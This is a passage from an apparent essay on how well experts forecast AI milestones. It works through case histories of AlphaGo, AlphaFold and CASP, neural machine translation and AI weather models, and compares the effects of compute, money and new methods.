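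During a game, the search used both networks. At each position in the tree it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability that the policy network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, n is the number of times it has tried this one, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1, N is 100 and P is 0.2. The second term is 2 before the first try, which is enough to get the move tried, and falls to about 0.1 after twenty tries, by which time the results matter more. A move with a P close to zero is hardly ever tried, so the search could ignore most of the 250 options. When it reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout. It finally played the move it had tried most often.

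In May 2014, a reader commenting on *The Mystery of Go* asked whether anyone had tried combining deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to play Go. The reader expected that such a program would not match the best existing ones.

### Hardware or method

In January 2016 David Silver, Aja Huang and 18 colleagues described AlphaGo in *Nature*. They rated versions running on different hardware, using an Elo scale tied to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908. The hardware consisted of CPUs, the main chips in ordinary computers, and GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once and suit neural networks.

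| Program | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |

The distributed version, which ran on many machines, beat Fan Hui. It used about 25 times the hardware of the single-machine version, according to Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol*. (Computer-go.info lists only 48 GPUs for the match, perhaps a mix-up with the single machine's 48 CPUs.) The single-machine version, with eight GPUs, was rated almost level with Fan Hui, so it might have won or lost the match. The distributed version was rated 232 points above him, which implied a win rate of about 79%.

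The full gap between Crazy Stone and distributed AlphaGo was 1,211 points. By one count, the extra machines supplied 250 of these, or 21%, and the method supplied the rest. A poster in the forum thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0* noted from the paper that the single machine had already won 494 of 495 games against other programs. But that machine had eight GPUs, which Crazy Stone did not have. Counting from the version with one GPU, hardware supplied 959 points, or 79%. This share is too high, because more than half of those points came from adding a second GPU, which suggests that one GPU could not keep up with the rest of the machine.

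Spending the same budget on hardware for the old method would not have reached the milestone in 2015. Crazy Stone on 1,202 CPUs would have had about 38 times its usual hardware. At 100 points per doubling, which is generous given the diminishing returns, it would have gained about 520 points. It would still have been more than 450 points below Fan Hui and expected to win about one game in 15. The programmers were right about their own programs, but they didn't foresee a method that could turn more chips into much stronger play.

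The budget also went toward finding that method. Training the policy network by self-play and training the value network each took a week on 50 GPUs, so a programmer with one GPU would have needed about a year for each, not counting failed attempts. Later versions needed much less hardware. Okun, who reported from AlphaGo's match against the top-ranked player Ke Jie in May 2017, wrote that the version used there ran on a single machine with a tenth of the computation of the version that beat Lee Sedol. DeepMind estimated that the newer version was three stones stronger.

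### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Brundage argued that the old trend was the wrong comparison because it described small teams with little hardware and data, and that forecasters should have expected a jump above it once a large company made a serious effort. He thought AlphaGo's reported performance might have been a few years ahead of schedule, but that it was not obvious whether it had departed from a trend adjusted for effort, hardware and data. His graph of AlphaGo's ratings, which *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) reproduces, shows that exponential growth in hardware brought only roughly linear gains in Elo. He concluded that people should see the advance as at least slightly less sudden than they had thought.

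The handicap games support "a few years". At the old rate of one stone a year, the programs of March 2014 would have reached an even match in 2018, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years earlier. Ratings from the computer Go server CGOS are less helpful. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) shows a big jump in 2016, when programs adopted deep learning, but the server was closed from 2012 to 2015, so some of the jump is ordinary progress from those years.

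Brundage adjusted the trend only after the event, which weakens his argument. As he admitted, hardly anyone was modelling how Go programs would improve with different amounts of money, so there was no adjusted forecast to compare with AlphaGo's results. Commercial interest in Go also gave no reason in 2014 to expect that a large company would take it up. The world market for Go software was then worth about a million dollars, while Google had reportedly just paid more than $500 million for DeepMind.

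DeepMind was new to computer Go, but two of the people who led the work on AlphaGo came from the field. Silver had written his doctorate at the University of Alberta on reinforcement learning in computer Go. Huang had written Erica, the program that beat Zen to win the 2010 Computer Olympiad, and Coulom had helped supervise his doctorate. Other Go programmers were therefore competing partly against colleagues who had a larger budget.

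### How one remark became an expert consensus

After AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had thought the milestone was a decade or more away. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna says that "many experts" had not expected it within the next decade, and Conn writes that most AI researchers had expected it to take close to a decade, but neither cites a survey. Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, told Conn that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon", which is good evidence that they were surprised but doesn't show when they had expected it.

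The claim that experts thought a computer win at Go was far off seems to come largely from Coulom's hedged guess of ten years, which his interviewer thought might even be too optimistic. Big Think summarised the interview with the words "Experts predict" and turned his ten years into a minimum. By 2019 one blogger was writing that most experts had thought the win was a couple of decades away.

Of the game-program specialists in the table who named a date or a limit, only Coulom was far too late. Hsu and Bowling gave limits that held, and Yamashita was a year early. The chess master David Levy, who is not in the table, was later still, giving a date of around 2035 in HuffPost. These are too few people to measure a bias, and their errors were not all in the same direction. Even taken literally, Coulom's guess was about eight years too late, and it was already old when people repeated it. In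 December 2014, nine months after his interview, Huang, Silver and two colleagues published a network that predicted expert Go moves, and another group at the University of Edinburgh had independently built one, according to course notes from the University of Alberta. Anyone who asked Coulom for a new forecast in 2015 could have told him that Google was working on Go.

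## Case history: protein structure prediction

After Go, DeepMind took up protein structure prediction, a problem that a few hundred academics were already working on. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids from DNA is cheap, but measuring the shape, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, takes months or years. By 2021 experimenters had worked out the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, while databases held billions of sequences (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). The milestone was a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence about as accurately as an experiment can measure it.

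### CASP and its score

In the early 1990s several groups announced that they could predict a protein's structure from its sequence. Some of them may already have known the answers, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). So in 1994 John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, and several colleagues started a blind test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which runs every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not published, or will soon find. Teams receive the sequences and have about three weeks to return predictions, which assessors score without knowing who made them. The targets are harder on average than a recently measured protein picked at random, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a 2021 review.

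CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages. Random guesses score about 20, and a prediction with the right overall arrangement scores about 50. Above 80 the fine details start to be correct, and above 95 a prediction is as good as a model built from experimental data.

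Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 round, describe the first round as sobering. The early rounds brought some gains, mostly from better ways of finding a relative of the target whose shape was already known. After the fifth round, in 2002, overall progress nearly stopped until 2016, and some in the field wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. The best predictions for the hardest targets, which have no known relative to copy from, still scored around 40.

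### The results of 2018 and 2020

DeepMind first entered in 2018, with AlphaFold. Several leading teams had adopted neural networks by then, and the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60. AlphaFold came first, but it gave the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. In *DeepMind and CASP14*, the crystallographer Helliwell gives the example of a receptor protein on which AlphaFold scored 78.0 and the best rival entry 68.7. Yang Zhang's group, the runner-up, was not far behind when easier targets were included.

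AlphaFold 2, a new design, won the 2020 contest by a wide margin, with a median score of 92.4 and the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. Moult described the gap on moderately hard targets to Scientific American in *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. The other comparisons here come from Lupas and colleagues and Jumper and colleagues.

| CASP in 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | Best of the rest |
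|---|---|---|
| GDT, moderately hard targets | around 90 | typically 75 |
| GDT, hardest targets | usually above 80 | below 60 |
| Median error in the position of the chain | 0.96 ångströms | 2.8 ångströms |

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington came second. CASP also ranks teams by how many standard deviations they score above the average team, summed over all targets. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 on this measure and Baker's team scored 92.1, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

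The predictions were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, remarked that the anonymous group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. Lupas's laboratory ruled out cheating with a protein whose structure nobody knew. The protein came from an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium, and the laboratory had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure from X-ray data. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point, the laboratory had the structure in half an hour.

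### What insiders had expected

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in 2018 with his own program, left the best record of what an insider expected. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018), an essay he wrote after the conference, he compared AlphaFold's gain with the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016. AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times that average, or 3.6 years of progress in two years, which put it roughly a year and a half ahead of the trend.

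He then estimated that if the steeper trend that included AlphaFold continued, programs would get the overall shape of most proteins right, with an average score of about 85, in two more rounds, or by 2022. But he saw no real reason to expect this without new ideas. He thought some colleagues had gone home too optimistic, because "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once". He expected programs to take about ten years, until the late 2020s, to get the fine detail right, with scores above 90 for most targets, though he did not put that date in the essay.

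DeepMind reached that accuracy in two years. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi corrected people who credited him with predicting this. He had not expected it before the end of the decade. Even when he heard, shortly before the conference, that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed a median score of about 80.

This miss is more informative than Rémi Coulom's guess about Go, because AlQuraishi made his forecast after DeepMind had entered the field. He knew roughly how many people it had and that it had far more computing power than he did. He must therefore have misjudged what the spending would buy or how hard the problem was, rather than failed to foresee the spending. His own explanation in 2020 was that the problem had turned out to be easier than insiders thought. Trend extrapolation, which had come within about two years in Go, also gave a date that was too late,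 even when the trend included DeepMind's first jump. The ten-year figure is weaker evidence because it is a memory from 2020, but it fits the 2018 essay, in which AlQuraishi doubted that there had been any detectable progress towards the accuracy that drug designers need.

Other insiders' remarks are consistent with this, but the next three are harder to score as forecasts because they were made after the event and gave no date. Janet Thornton, a structural biologist and former CASP assessor, told Scientific American that she had begun to think the problem would not be solved in her lifetime. Lupas and colleagues write that no one was prepared for the 2020 result. Moult, who has run CASP from the start, said in November 2020 that "in some sense the problem is solved", which is a judgement of the result, not a forecast. A doctoral student's account in the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's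 *CASP14* carries more weight because he had acted on his forecast. He had chosen to write his thesis on structure prediction, believing it would take several more years of work by many groups, and after the conference he thought he might have to change topic.

### Where AlphaFold's ideas came from

The first AlphaFold relied on an idea that academics had been working on since the 1990s. Suppose that two amino acids with opposite charges attract each other and touch in the folded protein. If a mutation reverses one charge, the two repel, and the protein is more likely to keep its shape if the other charge reverses as well. Biologists can line up the sequences of related proteins from thousands of species and look for positions that tend to change together. These positions are probably neighbours in the folded protein, and a list of neighbours largely determines its shape.

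For years these lists were unreliable, because positions can also change together through indirect links. Around 2010 several groups largely solved this by analysing all the pairs at once. In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group was the first to make deep neural networks work well for predicting which amino acids touch. A few weeks before the 2018 results, Xu published a program that predicted how far apart two amino acids were. Earlier programs had predicted only whether they touched.

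AlphaFold also predicted distances, and DeepMind seems to have had the idea independently. For each pair of amino acids, its network gave a probability to every range of distances. DeepMind combined these probabilities into a formula that scored any possible shape, then adjusted the chain step by step until the score stopped improving. Xu had kept only the most likely distance for each pair and used a simple folding program. Zhang's group had an excellent folding program but gave it only the list of neighbours. AlQuraishi believed that together the two groups knew enough to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold. They had not combined their methods because teams kept their work secret until each round was over. He thought that without DeepMind, the gain from combining them might have come one round later, in 2020.

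John Jumper, who led the project, told Scientific American that DeepMind tried to improve this design after 2018 but got stuck. The team then started again. Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold 2 as working on two tables at once. One holds the lined-up sequences of related proteins, which earlier programs had reduced to summary statistics before passing them to the network. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the target. The network passes information back and forth between the tables through 48 blocks. It uses attention, a technique from language processing that lets a network learn which parts of its input matter for each decision.

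The pair table has to describe a structure that can exist in space. If amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms apart, and B and C are also 5 apart, then A and C cannot be more than 10 apart. The designers built this in by having the network update each pair using the other two sides of every triangle the pair belongs to. A second stage then treats each amino acid as a separate piece, with its own position and orientation, and moves the pieces into place. The network feeds the result back to the start for another pass and makes four passes in all.

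DeepMind trained the network end to end, so an error in the final shape led to corrections in every part of it. It also used an early version to predict the unmeasured shapes of about 350,000 sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new version on these and the measured shapes.

AlQuraishi had himself built the first end-to-end trained model for proteins. It did badly in 2018, mainly because it made little use of related sequences. He therefore already had one of the main ingredients and still expected the result to take most of another decade. The measured structures were available too, since DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 only on those published by 30 April 2018, more than seven months before his forecast. He had warned that waiting for more data would not help, since experimenters were not producing new structures any faster. He was right about that,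 but the existing data turned out to be enough.

### What it cost

About ten researchers worked on the first AlphaFold, most of them specialists in machine learning. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, including David Silver, who had helped lead the work on AlphaGo. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips for about a week, then fine-tuned it for four days. It said this hardware was equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors. The Baker and Zhang groups said at the conference that they had trained their programs on about four graphics processors for a couple of weeks.

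By those figures, DeepMind used 25 to 50 times as much hardware. The student in the Oxford Protein Informatics Group put the difference at about 100 times. He estimated that repeating the training on rented machines would cost between $25,000 and $200,000, and that all the computing, including failed designs and tests, probably cost several million dollars.

The compute used in protein prediction had been growing by about 145% a year, according to the small set of records that Thompson and colleagues collected. At that pace, a 25- to 50-fold lead equals about four years of growth. AlQuraishi's forecast for fine detail was about eight years too late, so by this rough calculation compute alone would explain about half of the error. Compute also shortened the search for a design, because a test that took the Baker group a month would have taken DeepMind about a day.

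DeepMind also started from data that others had paid for. Experimenters, most of them in publicly funded laboratories, had deposited about 170,000 structures in an open archive, the Protein Data Bank. Helliwell quotes DeepMind's estimate that a structure costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $100,000 each, the archive would have cost about $17 billion. Public sequence databases mattered too. When DeepMind removed two large collections, made up mostly of sequences from soil, seawater and similar samples, AlphaFold 2's average score fell by 6.1 points. A company with the same budget in 2000 would have had far fewer structures to train on and would have been unlikely to pay for the rest.

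### Whether the budget explains the result

If money had been the main obstacle, the large drug companies should have made the advance first. A few million dollars is a small sum to them, they use protein structures every day, and some hold private collections that rival the public archive for certain protein families. Yet they spent almost nothing on methods for predicting structures. In 2018 AlQuraishi called it an indictment of their research that a company with almost no experience in molecular science had done it before them.

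His second essay helps explain why the drug companies stayed out. Most of the cost of a new drug comes in the later stages of development, which a predicted structure does not make cheaper, and chemists usually need to see the protein with a drug molecule attached, which AlphaFold 2 did not predict. Because the companies never tried, their absence doesn't show that spending money on the problem would have failed. It does show that a forecaster can't assume a rich organisation is likely to work on a problem merely because the problem is close to its business.

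Microsoft and the Chinese technology company Tencent are a better test, since both entered in 2020 and could have outspent any university. Tencent's public prediction server did well by ordinary standards. For the protein from Lupas's laboratory, 12 of the 20 highest-ranked groups submitted the server's prediction, some with small changes. But that prediction scored around 55, while AlphaFold 2's scored around 80. It is unclear how much either company spent, so this comparison shows only that having a wealthy owner was not enough.

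In December 2020 DeepMind outlined its method at the conference, without the details needed to copy it. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes how Baker's laboratory tried many ways of combining the ideas in that outline to build its own program, RoseTTAFold. The laboratory settled on a network that works on the sequences, the distances and the three-dimensional shape at the same time. By mid-May 2021, less than six months after the talk, RoseTTAFold was running in a public blind test, where over the next five weeks it beat every other server on 69 targets of medium or high difficulty.

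RoseTTAFold did clearly better on the 2020 CASP targets than every team except DeepMind, and it could predict the backbone of a medium-sized protein in about ten minutes on one ordinary graphics card. It was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2, and Baek and colleagues suggest that their hardware may be part of the reason. Their graphics processors had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so they showed the network pieces totalling 260 amino acids at a time.

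So an academic budget was enough to get most of the way once somebody had shown that the problem could be solved and roughly how. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale after 2018, when Baker's group built a program that outperformed the first AlphaFold with a smaller network. AlQuraishi had predicted that academics would catch up with that version quickly. He was right about how fast his field could copy a method, but far too pessimistic about how fast a newcomer could find a new one. DeepMind spent much of its money searching through designs that did not work, and a group that starts from the winning outline can skip that search.

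AlQuraishi gives most of the credit to the people on the team, then to the way DeepMind organised its work. Academic groups had more researchers and, combined, a fair amount of computing power. But they shared results only every two years, employed hardly any professional software engineers and lost their students just as they became expert. Each researcher also needed results under their own name. DeepMind's summary of AlphaFold 2 for the conference listed 18 joint first authors, which would do little for any one of them in a university career.

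He may be right, but organisation and money are hard to separate. A stable team of specialists needs salaries, and a university with the same funds could have hired engineers. The funding agencies lacked a plan to put that many people on one design. Forecasters could have seen the useful signs before 2018. The field had a public score and a large free data set, and neural networks had just started to work on the problem. AlQuraishi listed much the same features in 2020 when he tried to predict which problems DeepMind would choose next.

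### What is still hard

His next forecast was, if anything, too optimistic. In 2020 he expected that predicting complexes, in which several protein chains fit together, would be easier than the step DeepMind had just taken. There were perhaps a tenth as many measured examples to learn from, he noted, but he would not have bet on this being a serious obstacle. The 2022 round did bring what CASP calls an enormous increase in the accuracy of complexes. In 2024, however, the organisers saw signs of a plateau in some key areas. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* reports that half of that year's complexes received only partly good predictions and more than 30% proved highly difficult. The difficult ones included very large complexes and antibodies bound to their targets, for which there is often no shared evolutionary record to use.

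Predicting the structure of single proteins is now close to a solved problem. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the best predictions from all teams combined got every overall fold right in the 2024 round, though some irregular regions and shapes that depend on a neighbouring chain still caused errors. Predictions for RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions and does many other jobs in the cell, lag far behind those for proteins. Programs often predict short stretches correctly but get the overall structure wrong. *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* attributes this lag partly to RNA's flexible backbone and its sensitivity to the water and charged particles around it.

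In the 2026 round, a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including for overall score on single proteins and on complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a Xinhua news report. Their system runs several existing prediction programs side by side and picks the best candidate. Xinhua gave the team's rankings but not its scores, so the result does not show whether accuracy on complexes has started to rise again.

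## Case history: machine translation and weather forecasting

In Go and protein structure prediction, the specialists worked in small groups and the newcomer was far richer. In machine translation and weather forecasting, some of the incumbents had large budgets. Google already ran a translation service when neural networks began to compete with older methods. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works for 35 member and partner countries, had a supercomputer and one of the best global forecasting models. Both fields still changed methods within a few years, so they help separate the effect of money from the effect of a new method.

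### Neural translation before Google's system

For decades the standard translation programs were statistical, and most were phrase-based. A phrase-based program learns from millions of sentences paired with human translations. It cuts a new sentence into short runs of words, looks up likely translations of each, and searches for the combination that best fits the original and reads most naturally. Engineers build and tune the program's parts separately.

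A neural translation program translates with a single network. An encoder turns each word of the original into a list of numbers, and a decoder then produces the translation one word at a time. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the original sentence and the words already produced. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its words' probabilities, so a three-word translation with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets 0.36. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal added attention, which AlphaFold 2 later used, so that the decoder could use the original sentence again at each step.

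*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) names three weaknesses that had kept neural programs behind. The programs were slow to train and run, handled rare words badly, and sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh dealt with rare words by splitting them into common pieces, so that a network could translate words absent from its training data. Google's version, first developed for Japanese and Korean speech recognition, splits "feud" into "fe" and "ud".

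The table gives the scores that Wu and colleagues collected on tests from the 2014 WMT, machine translation's main yearly contest. BLEU is an automatic score out of 100 based on how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one.

| Program | English to French (BLEU) | English to German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| Neural, Montreal (2015) | – | 16.5 |
| Neural, Zhou and colleagues (2016) | 37.7, or 39.2 with a rule for rare words | 20.6 |
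| Neural, Google, one network | 38.95 | 24.61 |
| Neural, Google, eight networks combined | 41.16 | 26.30 |

For French, with 36 million public sentence pairs for training, neural programs had passed phrase-based ones before Google's paper. Google's single network did no better than the program by Zhou and colleagues. For German, with 5 million pairs, the Montreal program scored about four points below the phrase-based one, and Google's scored about four points above it. Anyone who followed the public scores in 2015 could have seen neural translation catching up.

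### What Google added in 2016

Google mostly added scale and engineering. Training a basic English–French network took about six days on 96 graphics processors. A university group with four such processors would have needed almost five months, even if the work had split perfectly. Google's private collections of translated sentences were also 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public ones. To make the service fast enough, Google could run the network on chips it had designed itself, which translated a test set 3.4 times as fast as ordinary processors.

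Each extra word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so a decoder that searches only for the most probable translation tends to choose one that is too short. Wu and colleagues also corrected for length and penalized translations when words in the original had received little attention. With the right settings, these smaller fixes raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 on the sentences used for tuning.

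Google replaced its phrase-based system with the neural one in 2016, and Wu and colleagues reported about 60% fewer translation errors. People fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64. The new system closed 60% of the gap between the old system and human translators, and this is what the reported error reduction measures. The gap to a perfect 6 shrank by only 25%. Across six translation directions, the new system closed between 58% and 87% of the gap to human translators.

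These were simple sentences that the raters saw one at a time, and the ratings were rough. One rater gave full marks to a French sentence that had grammatical mistakes and changed the meaning of the original. BLEU was becoming unreliable as well, and a large budget is less useful without a reliable score. When Wu and colleagues trained the network further to raise its BLEU score, the score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the raters' average fell from 4.46 to 4.44.

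Before 2016, critics had objected that neural translation was unreliable with rare words and expensive, "sometimes prohibitively so" with very large data sets, as Wu and colleagues put it. Whether a cost is prohibitive depends on the budget, so the objection about expense assumed a certain level of resources. But Wu and colleagues do not date the objections, so the objections cannot be used to show that specialists expected the change too late.

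Google was also an incumbent in translation, unlike DeepMind in Go. It was replacing its own product, and two of its researchers, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, had co-written one of the 2014 papers that started neural translation.

### What counts as matching a human translator

Microsoft soon announced a more ambitious milestone. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, counted a system as equal to people if raters' scores for its translations and for human ones did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Their newest system passed this test against professional translators on news sentences from the 2017 WMT contest. It also did significantly better than non-professionals recruited online.

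Under this definition, the same system could reach parity in a small test but not in a large one. If raters prefer the human translation in 55% of comparisons, a test with 100 comparisons would detect that preference less than one time in five, while a test with 1,000 would detect it about nine times in ten.

Five months after Microsoft's paper, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested its claim in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* by having people compare human and machine translations. The raters preferred the human versions more strongly when they judged whole documents than single sentences. Someone who sees only one sentence cannot tell whether a program has translated a name the same way throughout an article, or whether "it" refers to the right thing. Läubli and colleagues concluded that once translations are good, such errors decide which is better.

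Toral and colleagues re-examined Microsoft's claim the same month in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), under conditions they considered fairer. They noted that a Google paper had also promised to bridge the gap between human and machine translation, and that the language company SDL claimed to have "cracked" Russian to English. Claims of better-than-human results at WMT had appeared by 2019, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) examined them. Such evaluations also depend on the choice of judges. Wu and colleagues had observed in 2016 that even raters fluent in both languages do not always understand a sentence well enough to rate its translation accurately.

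The organisers of WMT have kept making the contest harder. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) gave its conclusion in its subtitle, "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". (An LLM is a large language model, a general-purpose system trained on huge amounts of text.) A year later, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) called for an end to testing on easy texts. For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) planned to have people compare the systems directly with one another, and to stop dropping weak systems based on an automatic score. It was also considering tests of tone, slang, glossaries and web page formatting.

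Specialists now build on general-purpose models themselves. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's entry for all 23 translation directions in the contest. A language model writes a series of translations of each passage, each meant to improve on the earlier ones. Language models then compare the translations in pairs, and the team submits the one that wins most often.

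The definition of the milestone can even decide whether a forecast was too late or too early. Suppose that in 2014 a translator had predicted that machines would match professionals in ten years. The forecast was six years too late by Microsoft's definition, but too early by the standard of the WMT organisers, who still regarded translation as unsolved in November 2024.

### What a 2021 review said about AI weather forecasts

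A conventional weather forecast has three main steps. First, in a step called data assimilation, forecasters estimate the current state of the whole atmosphere by combining a recent forecast with millions of measurements from satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations. A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into cells and solves the equations of physics to predict how each cell will change. Finally, statistical corrections adapt the result to particular places. Thompson and colleagues found that forecasts from models of this kind improved steadily with compute.

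In February 2021, Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, some of whom had built neural networks to forecast ozone pollution, reviewed whether deep learning (the use of large neural networks) could replace physics-based weather models. In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (2021), they thought it possible that physics-based models might one day become obsolete, but wrote that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first. They gave no date or budget, and said nobody could yet tell whether deep learning would replace most or all of the current systems.

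Their reasons were specific:

- Existing attempts to replace the whole process reached no more than about 24 hours ahead or used only a small part of the available measurements.
- Extreme weather is rare. A network learning to forecast very heavy rain in Germany would have fewer than ten examples per decade at any one place.
- Measurements have gaps and errors that drift over time.
- Networks could not estimate the uncertainty of a forecast as well as existing systems, which run many slightly different forecasts side by side.
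- A network that knows no physics may produce impossible weather, so Schultz and colleagues thought that a successful system would probably need some physical rules.

They also criticised some sceptics in their field, who had tested very simple networks and concluded that no network would work. A structural biologist could have made the same mistake with the Rosetta measurements.

### Three AI models in 2022

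Within two years of the review, teams led by technology companies published three AI models that make global weather forecasts on a grid of cells about 28 kilometres wide. Each model takes a recent state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later. It then uses each prediction as the next input until it reaches the day being forecast.

| Model | Published | Organisations | Training | Compared with ECMWF's physics model |
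|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | February 2022 | NVIDIA, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, universities | 64 GPUs, about 16 hours | similar up to three days ahead, slightly worse up to a week |
| Pangu-Weather | November 2022 | Huawei | 192 GPUs, about 15 days for each of four networks | 11% smaller error five days ahead on a main measure |
| GraphCast | December 2022 | Google | 32 of Google's AI chips, about four weeks | better on 90% of 1,380 measures |

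The approach predates the companies' work. Durran (2021), in *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?*, presented a network that forecast six quantities on a grid of about 1.4 degrees. Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in *FourCastNet*, forecast 20 quantities on a grid of 0.25 degrees, which has about 30 times as many points.

*Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) improved on FourCastNet in two ways. It modelled the atmosphere in three dimensions, where earlier networks had mostly used flat maps, and it used separate networks to forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. FourCastNet took 28 six-hour steps to forecast a week, and its errors built up over those steps, while a 24-hour network needs only seven. The main measure in the table is the height at which air pressure falls to about half its sea-level value. Five days ahead, Pangu-Weather's typical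 error was about 30 metres, against 34 for ECMWF's model and 47 for FourCastNet.

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, trained their network on its errors up to three days ahead, so that it learned to cope with its own mistakes. They also took more care than most to make the comparison fair. A network can score well by blurring its forecasts, because a storm predicted in slightly the wrong place counts as two errors, one where it was forecast and one where it occurred. When Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts by the amount that suited each best, GraphCast still did better on 88% of the measures. It did worst in the stratosphere, high above the weather that people notice. Without the two highest levels, it was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining measures.

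Training these models cost little compared with running a weather service. Pathak and colleagues estimated that training FourCastNet used about as much energy as ECMWF's system needs for one ten-day forecast with 50 variations. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, training would have cost about $3,000 for FourCastNet and about $830,000 for Pangu-Weather's four networks, not counting failed attempts. Money still helped, as Bi and colleagues stopped training at the limit of their budget while the forecasts were still improving. In a second paper titled *FourCastNet*, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (August 2022) cut the training time to 67 minutes by using 3,072 GPUs. They used JUWELS Booster, a supercomputer at the Jülich centre, where Schultz and colleagues had written their review.

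### Whether the review was wrong

Bi and colleagues quoted the sentence about fundamental breakthroughs and replied that the breakthrough had come "much earlier than they thought". This is unfair to Schultz and colleagues, whose review gave no date and examined whether a network could replace the whole forecasting process, starting from raw measurements. The three models of 2022 replaced only the middle step, the calculation of how the atmosphere changes.

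All three models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by running its physics model over decades of old measurements and correcting it with them. GraphCast, for example, was trained on the years 1979 to 2017. ERA5 has no gaps and is free to download, so it removed several of the obstacles on the review's list. FourCastNet could do well without any physical rules because a physics model had helped to produce its training examples. Lam and colleagues wrote that GraphCast should not be "regarded as a replacement" for traditional forecasting, because it depends on data that traditional methods produce.

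Schultz and colleagues did misjudge which part would be easier. Their review argued that deep learning was better suited to replacing the whole process than to replacing the physics model alone. The physics model was the easier target because ERA5 provided decades of clean examples of that step. Replacing the whole process has taken longer. In November 2026, according to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the centre was starting to run, in real time, a system that forecasts directly from measurements, without first estimating the state of the atmosphere. This is close to what Schultz and colleagues had in mind almost six years earlier, though the system has not replaced the existing process.

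### ECMWF's own AI model

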